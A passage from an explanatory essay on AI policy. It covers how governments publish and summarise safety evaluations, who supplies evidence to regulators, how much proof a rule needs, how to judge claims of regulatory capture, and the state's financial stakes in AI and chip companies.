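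A better rule would make publication the default and require written reasons for any exception. The institute could publish the main result and its limits at once, keep the dangerous details secret, and review them after 90 days. If the main result is itself too sensitive to publish, the full report could go to the relevant committees of Congress, where some members and staff can handle classified material. The rule should treat foreign and domestic models alike. Otherwise the public will hear mostly about the faults of foreign products and may wrongly conclude that domestic ones have fewer.

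The rule should also cover research that a new government finds awkward. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes a finished study in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The study stayed unpublished after Trump took office, reportedly because it might conflict with his policies. Agreeing on a fixed publication date before testing starts would make such a delay visible.

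### Bodies that summarise the evidence

A minister can't read every evaluation, so governments also pay experts to summarise the field. The best-known summary is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The British government pays for the secretariat, which is part of AISI.

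More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. Company staff are among the outside reviewers but have no veto. The report sets out evidence and does not recommend particular laws. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, which was still published.

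Governments have more control over the best-known reports on climate change, because their delegates approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line. In 2014 the delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts remained in the scientists' full report. Line-by-line approval weakens the text, but it also makes it harder for governments to reject the findings later. The AI report avoids this weakening, but governments are less committed to its findings.

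Paying for the secretariat could give Britain some influence over the report, because staff who organise drafts and meetings can affect which studies the writers notice. The report may also cite AISI's own evaluations. The writers can reduce the risk of undue influence by having someone outside AISI judge its work.

In August 2025, the United Nations set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve as individuals, write the reports themselves and must disclose financial and professional interests. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which stops one company from filling the panel. The UN supports the panel largely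 with existing staff but can also accept voluntary contributions, so it should publish who gives and how much.

The UN panel is to produce a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. Governments do not edit the text, so they can influence it mainly through appointments. Bengio sits on the panel, so when its report and his agree, a minister should not treat them as two fully independent opinions.

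Annual summaries struggle to keep up with the technology. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the two rates imply growth by a factor of:

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

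Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The February edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The shorter updates published between editions help, but a minister deciding about a new model still needs the latest evaluations alongside the report.

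### Who brings evidence into public consultations

Evidence also reaches governments through consultations, in which an agency asks the public for comments. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that the groups with the most money will dominate consultations through the volume of material they submit.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied who supplies the evidence in practice. They identified 40 US federal consultations on AI, run by ten agencies, that had each led to some government response. The consultations drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed mass mailings, unreadable files and comments under two pages, which left 2,664.

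They then used a language model to find the sources that each comment cited. When they compared its output with citations that people had marked by hand, about four in five of its extractions were correct, and it had found between 81% and 90% of the citations. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They estimated how citations varied with the type of commenter:

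log(expected citations) = a + b × (type of commenter) + c × log(number of words)

The model also allowed for differences between individual organisations and between consultations. It included comment length, so it compared a company's comment with a university's comment of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
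| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

In public comments, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through an information advantage. They note that companies can also exert influence in other ways, such as lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

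This is good evidence against a simple version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm agencies with references. It does not fully test the theory, because her concern is volume and the study holds length constant. The study also leaves out extra attachments, where a company would put 3,000 pages of technical studies. This omission may not matter much, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and many of those were duplicates, but a single attachment can be longer than hundreds of comments.

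Counting citations also misses information that only a company has. Suppose a developer writes that its unpublished tests found no danger in a proposed use of its model. The comment cites nothing, but the agency has no other source and may depend on it, which can lead to capture. A professor's comment with ten references would score far higher, even if it only gave officials information they could have found in a library.

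Some industry influence comes before public consultation opens. Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry dominated informal contacts with officials while the agency was still drafting its proposals. Public comments may then change little. In a study of 854 federal rules cited by Tran and colleagues, agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they referred to comments.

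The study takes its title from a distinction between two kinds of expert. An honest broker widens the range of options policymakers consider, while an issue advocate narrows it to favour one policy. The researchers treat civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. This seems too generous, since a campaign group can cite a court case, a government report and five papers that all support the same ban. The researchers acknowledge they did not record which options a comment endorsed or how it used each source.

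Their findings on self-citation are more useful to an official reading comments. More than half of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of 779, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all such citations. An agency could therefore check a short list of frequent self-citers without treating a whole sector as suspect. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and all types of commenter relied on them to a similar extent.

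### How much proof a rule needs

Developers and their critics both say that AI policy should follow the evidence, but they disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is thin. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should produce more evidence. They say governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers from legal threats, and monitor harm after release.

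Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demands for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. A high standard of proof also favours action on harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and it gives an advantage to whoever holds the data. If only the developer has records of what its models did, and a legislature will not act without them, the developer can prevent a rule by keeping them private.

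The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want laws that require disclosure of evidence, and Casper and his colleagues list 15 goals for such laws. The remaining dispute is over timing, and California's experience gives each side some support. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical analysis. Three of Bommasani's co-authors then led an expert report for the state, and exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed a law requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. People who wanted evidence first can point out that this law passed, though Casper's side can reply that it came a year later and is narrower than the vetoed bill.

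A worked example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a yearly £20m rule would prevent an accident costing £1bn, and experts think that the chance of the accident is either 1% or 5% a year, with both equally likely. The expected harm without the rule is:

(0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5%) × £1bn = £30m a year

The rule is worth adopting now, although nobody can prove whether the chance is 1% or 5%, because waiting a year for a study would cost the public £10m on average. The government should still pay for the study, because if the chance turns out to be 1%, the rule costs twice what it saves and should be repealed. If the rule cost £40m a year, the government would do better to commission a cheap study first and adopt the rule only if the chance proved to be 5%. The calculation assumes that the rule works and that the government can repeal it, which is often harder than expected.

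"Best available evidence" should therefore mean the evidence that exists on the day of the decision, with its limits, even if it does not settle the argument. How much evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do. After AISI's April test, a minister knew that an AI model could take over a weakly defended network in a simulation, but not how it would perform against a strong defence. That was enough to justify telling hospitals to update their software, which would be good advice whatever the model could do, but not enough to justify banning the model permanently.

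Officials should also ask why evidence is missing. If nobody has looked for a harm, the absence of reports shows very little. If a developer has relevant records and won't share them, officials could assume the upper end of the plausible range of risk until it does. In the example, that would mean assuming a 5% risk and an expected harm of £50m, which would justify even the £40m rule. This would give a developer with reassuring records a good reason to share them. It would be unfair to a developer that has no such records, so officials should first establish what it has. Experts with no stake in the outcome should set the range.

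## Judging whether safety rules serve the industry

Companies have strong reasons to influence the safety rules they must follow, even when the government writing those rules has good evidence. Some critics say developers use this influence to obtain weak rules or none at all, while others say they obtain demanding rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A single rule can fit both descriptions if it requires expensive paperwork that prevents few accidents.

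### Weak rules and rules that keep rivals out

People who make the first charge often cite SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety documentation and reviews for a narrow class of the most advanced models. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the tech industry fought even this limited bill as hard as they could.

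A rule can also be weak because it binds the wrong company. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report a fear that industry could obtain a law that puts duties on deployers (companies that build products on general-purpose models) but not on the models' developers. Such a law sounds reasonable, since the deployer knows whether the model is advising doctors or writing advertisements.

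*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to model safety regulation. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer then decides how safe and how capable to make its general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts that model for one field. In this game, a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would.

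An invented example shows one way this could happen. Without a rule, the developer brings a medical model to 4 on a ten-point safety scale, and the specialist raises it to 6. A new law then requires the specialist to reach 5. The developer knows the specialist must reach 5 from any starting point, so it does less work and delivers a model at 2. The specialist pays for three points of improvement and stops at the legal minimum, so safety falls from 6 to 5.

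In the game, suitable standards for both companies instead make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. These results depend on the game's assumptions and don't measure the effects of any real law, but they give legislators a reason to be careful when a developer suggests regulating only its customers.

The second charge goes back to Stigler. Dickinson applies it to technology and warns that early rules may lock in early designs. If a law required a particular method of testing models, companies that already used it would benefit, while a newcomer with a better method would have to ask the legislature for an amendment.

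Sincere campaigners can help such a law to pass. The economist Bruce Yandle called this the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, after American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a day without legal competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The comparison explains how campaigners could enrich a company without meaning to, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it.

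### How a fixed cost affects small and large companies

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5m a year for tests, lawyers and record-keeping. One developer has revenue of $20m and another has $50bn:

$5m ÷ $20m = 25%

$5m ÷ $50bn = 0.01%

The small company pays 2,500 times as large a share of its revenue. It might have to give up its model or sell itself to a bigger rival. The large company would hardly notice the cost, and it could easily gain more than $5m from losing a competitor.

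Now suppose that the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500m, as the Illinois audit law does. The small company pays nothing, and the large one still pays 0.01%. This gives the small company a slight advantage, so the $5m duty no longer supports the charge that the law keeps small rivals out.

A threshold moves the problem to medium-sized companies. A developer with revenue just over $500m would pay about 1% of it, 100 times the share that the largest developer pays. One with revenue of $490m might delay a new product to stay below the threshold. Phasing in the duties between revenues of, say, $500m and $2bn would reduce both effects.

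The threshold also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. Newsom used a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, which kept its costs away from small developers by covering only models that cost more than $100m to train. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

The cost of compliance may have little effect on competition to build the most advanced models. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. A $5m compliance cost would add 0.5% to a $1bn run, and a company that can raise $1bn can probably raise another $5m. The worry is more serious for a start-up that spends $200,000 adapting somebody else's model, if the law treats the start-up as a developer.

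Companies can use exemptions to weaken safety rules. Some interviewees described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. A legislature may write an open-source exemption for students and hobbyists that also covers a company with $50bn in revenue that publishes its models. Officials should therefore list the companies an exemption would cover before they adopt it.

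### What AI policy experts fear

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other non-profits. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked how industry was influencing American AI policy and counted the interviews in which experts named each channel of influence as important.

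| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing which facts to share or withhold | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people | 7 |
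| Media capture | Influencing journalists and news coverage | 7 |

Despite these numbers, most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening.

One of the two reasoned that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little market position to protect. That was plausible in early 2024, but it is much less so now that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate is above $65 billion, according to one source. The same experts might worry more about barriers to entry today.

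The interviews have other limits. The researchers chose people partly through their own contacts, though they sought a range of political views. They also showed each expert a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers. Almost every expert (15 of 17) had agenda-setting in mind, but that count does not measure whether agenda-setting changed any policy.

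Interviews still suit this subject because much of the influence happens in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, a difference that a researcher would miss by reading only press releases.

### Counting influence in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for signs of industry influence. They wrote a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. At least two team members then read each article and marked the mechanisms it described.

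The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had collected while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The researchers narrowed 24,629 news search results to 683 Reuters articles with relevant titles, then to 181, and sampled the 75 from those.

The team recorded 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. All 25 articles in the first set contained at least one, as did 64 of the 75 Reuters articles in the second. In 49 of the 100 articles, the team also found an argument that served to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15).

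The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters set, and the hiring of former officials or similar moves appeared in 24% of the first set and 5% of the Reuters set. People worried about capture naturally save articles about lobbying. The Reuters figures are better evidence of what ordinary news coverage contains, though Reuters can report only the meetings it hears about.

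The readers also disagreed often. Before discussing their answers, two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any instances they couldn't agree on. This makes the final list more conservative, but another team could easily get a different total from 249.

Many of the 249 instances, such as breaking existing laws or exaggerating what a technology can do, would not count as capture under a strict definition. A developer that copies millions of books without permission may break copyright law without making that law serve developers. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than a count of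 news articles can support.

### Why safety rules may be easy to capture

Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. The reference site Longterm Wiki, which carries the paper's abstract, gives three reasons in its summary: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold most of the power.

Each reason is plausible. Officials who can't follow a technical argument have to trust somebody who can. A frightened public may accept a rule without asking who wrote it. Three or four companies can agree on a common position more easily than 3,000 small ones can. But complexity and high stakes are also the main reasons for having safety rules, so the argument supports careful drafting at least as much as fewer rules. The argument is also a prediction, with no example of a rule that industry has captured.

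Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technologies and methods companies present as protecting the public can also help those companies avoid regulation or change its direction. They take the distinction between avoiding regulation and changing it from the law professor Tim Wu, who used it in 2003 to explain how developers designed file-sharing software around copyright law.

Google's response to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act is an example of avoidance, because it promoted techniques that can leave regulators with no data to inspect. Google wanted the Act to give priority to techniques that train a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, which can protect privacy. It then pointed out that a company using them would find it hard to show that its data met the Act's requirements, or to give regulators direct access to the data.

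Developers can use evaluations to influence regulation before it is written. They have promised stronger safeguards when evaluations show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. According to Yew and Judge, developers present these evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises. But developers also call the science of evaluation "nascent". In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the US government that the government should help the science mature.

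If evaluations are reliable enough for deciding when a developer must tighten its own safeguards, a legislature can reasonably ask why they are not reliable enough to use in a law. A developer could answer that it can replace a poor test in a week, while a legislature may need years. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weak objection to a statute that requires some form of testing and lets an agency update the details.

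Yew and Judge do not claim that safety methods are useless. They base their analysis on public documents chosen to illustrate their argument, so they can't show how often companies use safety language this way or whether it works. Anthropic's position also changed as the bill did. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI continued to oppose the bill.

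The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to trace a provision to a company's request. Google asked the Commission to leave open-source software outside the Act, and the final version exempted much of it, with exceptions that include high-risk uses. But non-profit and academic developers wanted an exemption too. Google may have influenced the law, and someone would need the negotiators' drafts and correspondence to establish that it did.

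### Lobbying and election spending

Spending on federal lobbying is better documented, because American companies that employ lobbyists must report it every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76m for 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3m. Meta reported about $26m, but it also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and children's safety online.

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. The count doesn't measure how much time each lobbyist spent on AI, so one who raised it once may be counted the same as one who worked on nothing else.

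Election spending is much larger than spending on lobbying. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, said it raised $125m in 2025, about 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying that year. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future's main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier developers.

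AI companies had no single position in the 2026 elections. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20m gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while Meta has funded its own super PACs. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to say which companies wanted what.

Original records matter here because secondary accounts contain mistakes. Birhane and colleagues write that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1m to Donald Trump's campaign. The money went to his inauguration, and Apple's share came from its chief executive, Tim Cook. US law bars companies from giving directly to a presidential campaign. A payment after an election can still buy goodwill, but it can't have helped the candidate win.

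None of these sums shows that policy changed. A company may spend $3m on lobbying and lose, or spend nothing and get what it wants because officials already agree with it. The federal reports list the bills lobbyists worked on, but don't have to state whether the company supported a bill or which words it wanted to change.

### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture is useful because it covers results as well as effort. Each of its three parts needs its own evidence.

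| What to show | Evidence that helps | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A defensible account of the public interest | Stated aims, with costs and benefits that others can check | Treating one's own preferred policy as the public interest |
| A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's | Successive drafts, budgets, enforcement records | Comparing a law with an ideal that nobody could have passed |
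| Industry action that plausibly caused the shift | Letters, meeting notes, wording copied from a company's proposal | Assuming that whoever gained must have been responsible |

The public interest is already hard to define in AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation should achieve, their answers included 14 different goals. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews wanted to prevent harm, but they differed over aims such as innovation, national competitiveness and power for local communities. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about preventing accidents may therefore disagree about whether a strict testing law is a shift towards the public interest or away from it. People who allege capture don't have to settle this disagreement, but they do have to say which definition of the public interest they are using.

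To show that industry caused a shift, the accuser also has to consider what would have happened without the company's involvement. If a governor had already decided to veto a bill before a developer's lobbyist arrived, the visit did not cause the veto. A dated memo from the governor's office could show when the governor decided, which evidence of a meeting alone could not.

A company's support for a rule doesn't meet this standard. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that a company might want regulation because it cares about public safety, wants to look good, or wants rules that don't keep changing. A large company might also want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up. Only the last reason points towards capture, and the company's public statement could be the same in every case.

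Support is still weak evidence. Take 100 proposed safety rules, of which 20 would serve large developers at the public's expense and 80 would serve the public. Suppose that large developers support 80% of the harmful rules, because they gain from them, and 40% of the good ones:

20 × 80% = 16 harmful rules with developers' support

80 × 40% = 32 good rules with developers' support

16 ÷ (16 + 32) ≈ 33%

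In an invented example, a developer's support for a rule raises the chance that the rule is harmful from 20% to 33%. That justifies a closer look, but a legislature that rejected every rule with a developer's support would lose 32 good rules to avoid 16 bad ones. Somebody with a lower opinion of developers would choose different percentages, but support would prove capture only if developers never supported a good rule.

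### OpenAI and the American testing centre

OpenAI's request for more money and support for CAISI, the centre that tests its models, could look like an attempt to get a friendly tester.

One defensible view is that the public interest requires the government to be able to test powerful models without relying on their developers. CAISSI has only $10m a year, so by that standard more money would help the public. A serious objection is that the public interest requires tests developers can't refuse, and that Congress would be less likely to mandate them if it had a better-funded centre that relies on voluntary testing. This objection doesn't make the current $10m adequate, because compulsory tests would cost money too.

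The charge of capture is difficult to support because policy has barely changed. Congress has not passed the bill that would double the centre's budget, so there is no increase to attribute to OpenAI's influence. OpenAI's lobbying to preserve the centre's power also seems to have failed, since White House officials reportedly took more control.

There is also little sign that OpenAI caused the support that does exist. The bill's sponsors, who come from both parties, may have listened to OpenAI, but they may also have noticed that the British institute had more money or that the centre had lost two directors in a few months.

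The charge would become more plausible if OpenAI had asked for something in return. The House draft that offered the centre $100m a year would also have overridden many state AI laws. If OpenAI's lobbyists told members of Congress that a well-funded federal centre made state laws unnecessary, the money could be part of a deal that left developers with fewer duties overall. An accuser would need the lobbyists' emails or briefing papers, and then a law that reflected the deal. It would also help to know whether the centre treated OpenAI's models more leniently than other companies', but outsiders can't check this while the centre publishes no assessments of the models.

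On the present evidence, OpenAI's request does not meet the standard for capture. OpenAI probably expects to benefit, since a favourable report from a respected government tester would reassure its customers. But the public would also benefit from that report if the test was honest.

### Developers' support for SB 813

Developers' backing for California's SB 813 deserves more suspicion, because the law lets developers choose and pay the organisations that check them. Applying the three steps still leads to a less certain conclusion than that fact suggests.

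The public interest lies in having safety checks people can rely on because the checker loses nothing by reporting a failure. The payment rules clearly fall short of this. But it is also defensible to give more weight to increasing the number of qualified checkers, since only a handful of groups can do the work. On that view, a voluntary scheme with state-approved checkers is a sensible first step, even if developers pay.

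Whether policy shifted depends on the starting point:

| SB 813 compared with | Direction of the change |
|---|---|
| No law on such checkers | Towards the public, if the state's standards are good |
| The early version, which gave certified developers strong protection in court | Towards the public |
| A system in which the state assigns and pays checkers | Towards the industry |

The early version of the law is the most useful comparison for detecting influence, because legislators considered it. Developers lost their most valuable benefit between that version and the final law, which is the opposite of what we would expect from simple capture. However, they may have gained something smaller in the same negotiations, such as looser payment rules, and a reader can't tell from the final law whether they did.

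The comparison with assigned checkers supports the charge only if California might realistically have adopted such a system. If a legislator proposed it and dropped it after a developer objected, an accuser could point to a change in the proposal and a plausible cause. If nobody proposed it, the accuser has shown only that a better law was imaginable.

The legislature's committee analyses list the groups that supported or opposed each version of the bill, and could show whether a developer's support began before or after the legal protection disappeared. California's lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on, but not the amendments it asked for. The missing evidence is therefore mostly in letters to the bill's author and in drafts that circulated between his office and the developers. An accuser would also need to know how developers used the law, because hiring a demanding checker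 would weaken the charge and shopping around for a lenient one would strengthen it.

It is therefore still unclear whether SB 813 is a case of capture. If such records showed that developers had obtained the payment rules, SB 813 would probably be a case of weak capture, since a voluntary scheme with state-approved checkers may still be better than no scheme. California could then keep the scheme and change who assigns the checkers.

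### When fear of capture helps companies avoid rules

In reply to the second charge, people who favour strong safety rules say that warnings about capture can themselves serve companies that want no rules, because "this law will only help the giants" sounds better than "this law will cost us money". Wei and colleagues lend this some support by questioning the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which later became a main backer of Leading the Future.

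When SB 1047 was close to passing, several large developers fought it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They should have welcomed the bill if demanding safety rules mainly protected them. The bill also exempted models that were cheap to train, so it would have imposed few direct costs on small companies. The claim that it would entrench large developers was therefore weak.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models. Yet according to the LessWrong post *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, OpenAI lobbied to stop the EU from classifying its GPT models as "high risk", which would have brought strict legal duties. This lobbying also suggests that OpenAI did not want demanding rules as a barrier to rivals, although a company with that aim might want licensing in one country and an exemption in another if it expected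 to get the first licence.

The reply goes too far if it treats every warning about capture as a trick. Dickinson makes the argument as a law professor, and a $5m fixed cost is 25% of revenue for a company that takes in $20m, regardless of who points it out. Self-interest is a reason to check a claim about capture, as it is when a developer supports a rule.

The reply also has to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of evidence if it claims that fear of capture has kept rules weak. Newsom's veto message doesn't provide that evidence. He argued that SB 1047 covered too few models, and did not say that it would protect large developers from competition. Lobbying may have influenced his decision, but there is little evidence that the argument about capture had much influence on it.

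A legislator who hears a warning about capture can ask the critic which amendment would remove the problem, and might offer an exemption for companies with revenue below $500m, free government testing for small developers, or state-assigned checkers. A critic who accepts one of these was probably worried about capture. One who rejects them all may have good reasons to oppose the rule, such as doubting that it will prevent accidents, but should argue for those reasons openly.

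A similar question for large developers that support a rule is whether they would still support it if they had to pay their small rivals' compliance costs. If 20 small companies each faced a $5m bill, a developer with revenue of $50bn could pay for all of them with 0.2% of its revenue. Agreeing to pay would be good evidence that the developer did not want the rule as a barrier, but refusing would prove little, since few companies want to pay a competitor's bills.

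## Keeping the state's financial interests apart from safety decisions

A government can write a safety rule without help from developers and still hesitate to enforce it, because enforcement may cost the government money. If the state owns part of a company, taxpayers lose money when a bad test result lowers the share price, and so does any minister who owns shares in it. A law that makes ministers sell their shares leaves the state's stake in place, so the two interests need separate remedies.

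### How a state or its officials can gain

| Source of gain | Who receives it | How closely it depends on one company |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and economic growth | The treasury | Loosely, since rivals pay tax too |
| Shares | The treasury or a public fund | Closely |
| A cut of sales | The treasury | Closely, if few companies pay it |
| Government contracts | Agencies that get a cheap or useful service | Closely, once an agency relies on one model |
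| Officials' private holdings | The official | Closely, unless the official owns only broad funds |

Every government that taxes AI companies already has some interest in their success. US federal corporation tax takes 21% of taxable profits, more than a 5% shareholder could expect to receive. But if a safety decision sends customers from OpenAI to Google, Google's tax payments rise as OpenAI's fall, whereas a state-owned stake in OpenAI would lose value. The stake would therefore give the state a reason to favour OpenAI over its competitors.

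The following figures are an illustration. Investors valued OpenAI at $852bn in March 2026. If the US government owned 5% of it and a safety decision cut its value by a tenth, the state would lose about $4.3bn:

5% × $852bn = $42.6bn

10% × $42.6bn = $4.26bn

That loss is over 400 times the $10m a year that CAISSI receives for testing models, but less than $13 for each of 340 million Americans. If the decision prevented $10bn of expected harm, the public would be better off by more than $5bn. But the loss would appear in the share price the next day, whereas nobody would see the accident that had been prevented.

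An official who privately owned $40m of the shares would lose $4m from the same decision and, as one of 340 million people, receive about $29 of the benefit. Personal profit is therefore a worse influence than public revenue, because the official keeps the gain while other people bear nearly all of the harm. Public revenue can still distort a decision, even though the public shares in both the gain and the harm.

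### What the United States already owns

The federal government has quickly bought stakes in companies during President Trump's second term. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its total from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Mint reports 43 announced deals worth about $30bn, including warrants (rights to buy shares later) and deals that have not closed, such as most of the government's nine investments in quantum computing. Earlier governments also bought shares, notably in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress had authorised those purchases.

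Most of the deals involve chips, minerals, energy or quantum computing, and none of the companies CBS News lists is a frontier developer. The largest is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9bn for a 9.9% stake, using grants and other support it had already awarded the company but not yet paid, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

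Intel's directors apparently felt they had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers made public by a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief was also advised that refusing would "have consequences". The papers were prepared for the board, and the full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request. Still, the papers give developers another reason to be wary when CAISSI, which is part of the same department, asks for an unreleased model.

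The value of the government's stake in Intel rose to as much as $61bn, then fell to about $41bn, still more than four times what it paid. Primack notes that Trump regularly boasts about the gain. When a president follows a share price so closely, his advisers may hesitate to recommend a decision that would lower it.

### Payments on chip sales to China

In August 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, sell its H20 chip in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The payment seems never to have become a formal charge. Nvidia's finance chief said that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had received some licences but had not yet shipped any chips under them, according to a company filing quoted in Capital Brief. There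 was probably little revenue to share in any case, because Chinese officials soon told companies not to buy the H20, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%* (UDN).

A different charge did take effect. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The following month he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of imported chips not intended for US use, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. The tariff covers the H200 because the chip must enter the United States for independent testing before it goes to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips on their way in.

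Sales were small at first, but Nvidia sold $2.4bn of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If the tariff applied to that whole sum, it raised:

25% × $2.4bn = $600m

By November Nvidia had stopped these shipments without publicly explaining why, so the government can't count on the money. But while such a tariff is in force, the state earns money by approving exports that it restricts for national security reasons. An official deciding on a licence should consider only what a Chinese buyer might do with the chips. The tariff does discourage some sales by making the chips more expensive, as its supporters could point out, but a ban would discourage all of them without giving the state any revenue from approvals.

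### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

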